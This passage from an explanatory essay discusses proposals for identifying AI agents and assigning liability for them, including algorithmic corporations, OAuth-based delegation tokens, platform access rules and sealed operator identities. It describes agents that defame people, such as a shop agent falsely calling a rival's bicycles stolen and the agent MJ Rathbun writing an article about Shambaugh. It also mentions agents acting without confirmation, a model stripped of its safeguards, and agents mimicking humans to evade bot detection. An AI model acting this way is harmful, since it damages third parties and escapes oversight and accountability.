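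Arbel and colleagues want both because they expect many harms that even a careful owner could not have prevented. In those cases, they argue, making the owner pay deters nobody, so the law needs a way to put pressure on the AI.

### A company that AIs would run

One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and use it to issue other AIs tokens that grant limited powers, such as spending up to $100. Outsiders could check a token and its limits almost instantly in a public registry, much as browsers check the identity of websites billions of times a day. Every act would leave a signed record linking the token to the company and its owner.

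The company's property is supposed to provide thick identification. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a court can take a company's money. The AI manager would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

This is more plausible for an AI that manages a warehouse than for one that writes replies, because the latter costs little to run and needs hardly any property. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than they had put into the company. Suppose the shop's agent belonged to an A-corp with $500, and its accusation cost the rival $40,000. The rival would know whom to sue but might recover only $500. A court could still hold the shop's owner personally liable if the owner had ordered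 the accusation or had left the company with too little money, but the rival would have to prove that as well. Without the A-corp, the rival could sue the shop directly, so the proposal could leave people whom an agent defames worse off.

The secret key is another weak point. Any act carrying the company's certificate would count as the company's act, and the company could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its powers. That would spare outsiders a dispute about authority, but anyone who stole the key could issue statements that counted as the company's.

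Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but somebody harmed by a stranger's agent never had that choice, and some platforms would rather not check who is behind an agent. They propose that the law eventually require public-facing agents to register, and require businesses and platforms to check that they have.

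### Three tokens and one reply

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest proposal that needs no new kind of company. It extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the person is. Neither was designed for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that with unmodified OAuth an agent may reuse its user's token, so its requests appear to come from the user. The buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard had much the same problem.

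South and colleagues would use three tokens:

- *A user ID token*, which an identity provider issues after the user logs in, and which shows who the user is.
- *An agent ID token*, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- *A delegation token*, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

Suppose the bicycle shop joins a platform that uses this system:

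1. The owner logs in with the identity provider and registers the agent there.
2. The owner signs a delegation token that allows the agent to answer people who mention the shop, up to 50 times a day, until the end of the year.
3. A commenter asks the shop whether a rival's bicycles are stolen. The agent writes "Yes, most of them" and submits the reply with its tokens.
4. The platform verifies the owner's signature and asks the identity provider whether both ID tokens are valid. It also checks that the owner hasn't revoked the delegation and that the reply is within its limits.
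5. Every check succeeds, so the platform publishes the reply under a label that names the shop and its agent.
6. The rival complains, and at 9:20 the owner revokes the delegation token. The platform rejects the agent's next reply.

The rival knows at once whom to sue, and the owner can hardly deny having let the agent answer comments. But the system worked as designed and still let through a false accusation. Revoking the token doesn't delete the reply, so the owner has to delete it separately. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the platform. If the platform checks each token only once an hour, the agent might keep posting until almost 10:20.

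A narrower delegation would not easily have prevented the accusation, because the tokens control where an agent speaks much better than they control what it says. South and colleagues point out that ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of the accounts, files or tools an agent may use. A rule such as "accuse nobody of a crime" depends on what a sentence means, so a language model would have to interpret it. They consider that interpretation too unreliable to use alone.

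The tokens are also only as reliable as the identity behind the first one. South and colleagues allow that identity to be anything from an e-mail account to a stronger form of digital identity. If somebody used an e-mail address they had created five minutes earlier, all the signatures would be valid but would not lead to an identifiable person.

Official standards work has started with easier cases. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how OAuth, OpenID Connect and other standards could apply to agents. Two of their questions are directly relevant to public replies: how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof, and how to trace its actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. But the project concerns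 agents inside organisations, such as those that manage calendars or develop software, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. A later round might cover public-facing agents.

NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November 10 talk by one of the draft's authors. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned.

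### Who may turn an agent away

If platforms could verify whose agent they were dealing with, they would have less excuse for blocking all of them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, object that platforms often treat an agent acting for a user like a malicious bot. They propose three principles:

- *Delegation.* People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent.
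- *Transparency.* Platforms should disclose which agents they restrict and why. Agents should disclose that they are agents and whom they act for.
- *Proportional restriction.* Platforms should restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and by the least restrictive means that works. Fraud, server load and other people's privacy are good reasons, but protecting the platform's own agent from competition is not.

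X requires its approval for AI-written replies but publishes no criteria. Under these principles, it would have to say how it decides and explain why its limits on uninvited and repeated replies aren't enough.

Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to a browser, since a platform shouldn't care which one you choose. The analogy is persuasive when the agent compares prices or reads the news, but much less so when it speaks, because a browser doesn't compose sentences and the person who receives them may care whether anybody meant them. Pattison and colleagues partly accept this, and would let platforms keep agents out of places such as support groups if the platforms gave a specific justification. They also don't object to Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing and creating articles in March 2026.

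Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, give the platform's interests more weight. They oppose giving the platform an unlimited veto, because it could wait until developers had invested in adapting their agents to its service and then block them or demand a share of the profits. But they also argue that if users could bring in any agent they liked, its maker would have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people. They consider this risk most serious in closed social networks, where an agent reads messages from people who never agreed to it and who can't tell whether a human wrote the reply.

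*Certified delegation* is a proposal to give protected platform access to agents that meet published standards for security, record-keeping and user control. Platforms could refuse other agents. Permission to summarise messages would not include permission to send them, and a message that materially affected someone else would need separate confirmation. The confirmation rule would probably have required Muse to ask Robb before inviting a buyer to his building.

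In practice, the two proposals differ in who has to justify themselves first. Pattison and colleagues would make the platform show that there is a risk, whereas Zhang and Xu would make the agent's maker show that the risk is under control. The second approach seems better for agents that speak in public, because many of the people a false reply can hurt have no dealings with the user or the platform. However, Zhang and Xu concede that strict certification can become a barrier to entry, and a hobbyist would find certification harder to pay for than Meta would.

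Zhang and Xu's simulations don't settle the question. In an imaginary social network worth $30 billion a year, letting users decide was better than letting the platform decide by only $70 million, or about 0.2%. In an imaginary shopping service, the advantage was about 1%. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate their argument rather than estimating them from real platforms. Almost all the benefit of certification in these examples came from greater investment in agents rather than reduced harm.

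Their proposed division of liability leaves a gap for public speech. The agent's maker would answer for acts outside the user's permission and for "unsafe automation under its control", and the account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions or deliberate misuse. The shop agent's false reply about a rival was within its permission, and the owner intended no harm. Neither the maker nor the owner would clearly be liable unless a false statement counts as unsafe automation.

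No legislature has adopted either proposal. Pattison and colleagues say their work is very close to the AI AGENT Act, which US senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026.

### Operators who never register

South and colleagues suggest that a company could register an agent automatically when a customer creates it. Meta could do this easily, but Robb's identity was never in doubt. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model without telling anybody, and if someone assembles an agent from downloaded parts, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, no company can register it. The system would therefore work best for people who are already easy to find.

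Model makers could train their models to identify themselves, but Arbel and colleagues note that users can get around such training. They cite a version of a public OpenAI model that other people had stripped of most of its safeguards.

Platforms could instead refuse any agent without a credential. Number plates are useful even though some criminals remove them, because a police officer can see when a car has none. An unregistered agent that works through an ordinary browser is harder to spot because it looks like a person. Pattison and colleagues report that agents can now avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. If the law made platforms share liability for agents they failed to check, as Arbel and colleagues suggest it might, a platform's safest course would be to demand proof of identity from everybody. People who have never used an agent would then lose their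 anonymity because of those who misuse one. Operators can also avoid the check by publishing on their own websites.

A voluntary credential would still be useful. The shop's customers could distinguish its real agent from an impostor, and a platform could give registered agents more freedom, for instance by letting them send more replies. The credential would not stop a determined harasser, but these benefits might persuade a curious hobbyist to register. The person who set up MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" seems closer to the hobbyist.

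### Permission to speak and approval of the words

The shop's delegation token proves that the owner let an agent answer comments, but not that the owner approved the answer about the rival. That distinction can decide a defamation case, because fault may depend on what the owner knew about the particular statement.

A stronger system could record approval separately. Before publication, the owner's phone would show the exact text, and the owner would sign it digitally. Changing a single word afterwards would invalidate the signature. The signature would prove that someone had approved this text, though not that they had read it carefully. Too many requests would cause what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", the reflexive approval that Meta's executives feared with Muse. The program could limit requests by asking for a signature only when a reply names a person, a price or a meeting,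 but it would have to recognise those replies correctly.

Such signatures could also discourage the care they are meant to record. Signing a false accusation creates strong evidence against the owner, who could avoid this by letting the agent post unread and then saying they never saw the post. The record would help victims only if courts were willing to treat a missing signature on a risky post as a sign of carelessness. The European Union's labelling exception for reviewed text gives owners a small incentive to have posts reviewed. A signature could help to prove that the review took place, though it wouldn't show that the reviewer had checked the facts.

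Reliable logs would help establish whether an operator ordered what an agent said. Scott Shambaugh could only estimate the odds that MJ Rathbun's operator had ordered the article about him. A tamper-proof record of the operator's instructions, of the kind Booth and colleagues ask about, could have shown whether the operator did. But someone would have had to make the operator keep the record and hand it over.

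### A name under seal

Tying every agent to a named person would deny people who speak through a program the anonymity that Margaret McIntyre had with her leaflets. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where people may act anonymously, their agents should by default show only that somebody has authorised them. South and colleagues describe digital credentials that can do this, because the holder chooses which facts to reveal. They also see a privacy risk in central identity providers, which could record every service where a person's agent appears.

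An agent that shows only that it is authorised protects its operator well but leaves a victim with nobody to sue. The obvious compromise is for an intermediary to hold the operator's name and release it only under a court order. Arbel and colleagues sketch this in a few sentences, comparing it to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is and can be legally compelled to disclose the name. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their article, where they write that A-corps would "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". For political speech, having an intermediary hold the name is clearly preferable to making it public.

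The intermediary would check an operator's identity document and issue a numbered credential. Readers would see that the account was automated and which operator ran it, identified by a number such as 48213. Courts can already order platforms to hand over an account's e-mail address and login records, but these may not identify the operator, whereas the intermediary would have a name it had checked.

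American judges have already had to decide when to reveal an anonymous speaker's name. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to identify an anonymous critic who had written about him online. The state's Supreme Court held that he first had to produce evidence for every part of his defamation claim that he could prove without knowing the critic's name. It then found that the posts were opinion, so the critic stayed anonymous. This test protects people from lawsuits whose real purpose is to expose them. The same test could also have kept Shambaugh from learning who ran the agent MJ Rathbun, since much of the article about him was opinion.

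A court order also costs far too much for a small loss, such as a wasted half-hour drive. The intermediary could instead forward complaints without revealing the operator's name. An operator who had received a complaint could no longer claim ignorance, and might correct the post. The intermediary could also hold a deposit to cover small claims. Zhang and Xu suggest something similar for the makers of high-risk agents, who might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification.

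A single intermediary that held the names of everyone who speaks through an agent would attract hackers, and a government that persecutes its critics could get a court order for those names. Having several intermediaries in different countries would limit the damage from any one leak or abusive order. But it would also let a dishonest operator choose one that ignores foreign courts, or pay somebody else to register. A victim who obtained a court order might then get no name, or only the name of a stranger who was paid $50 to register.
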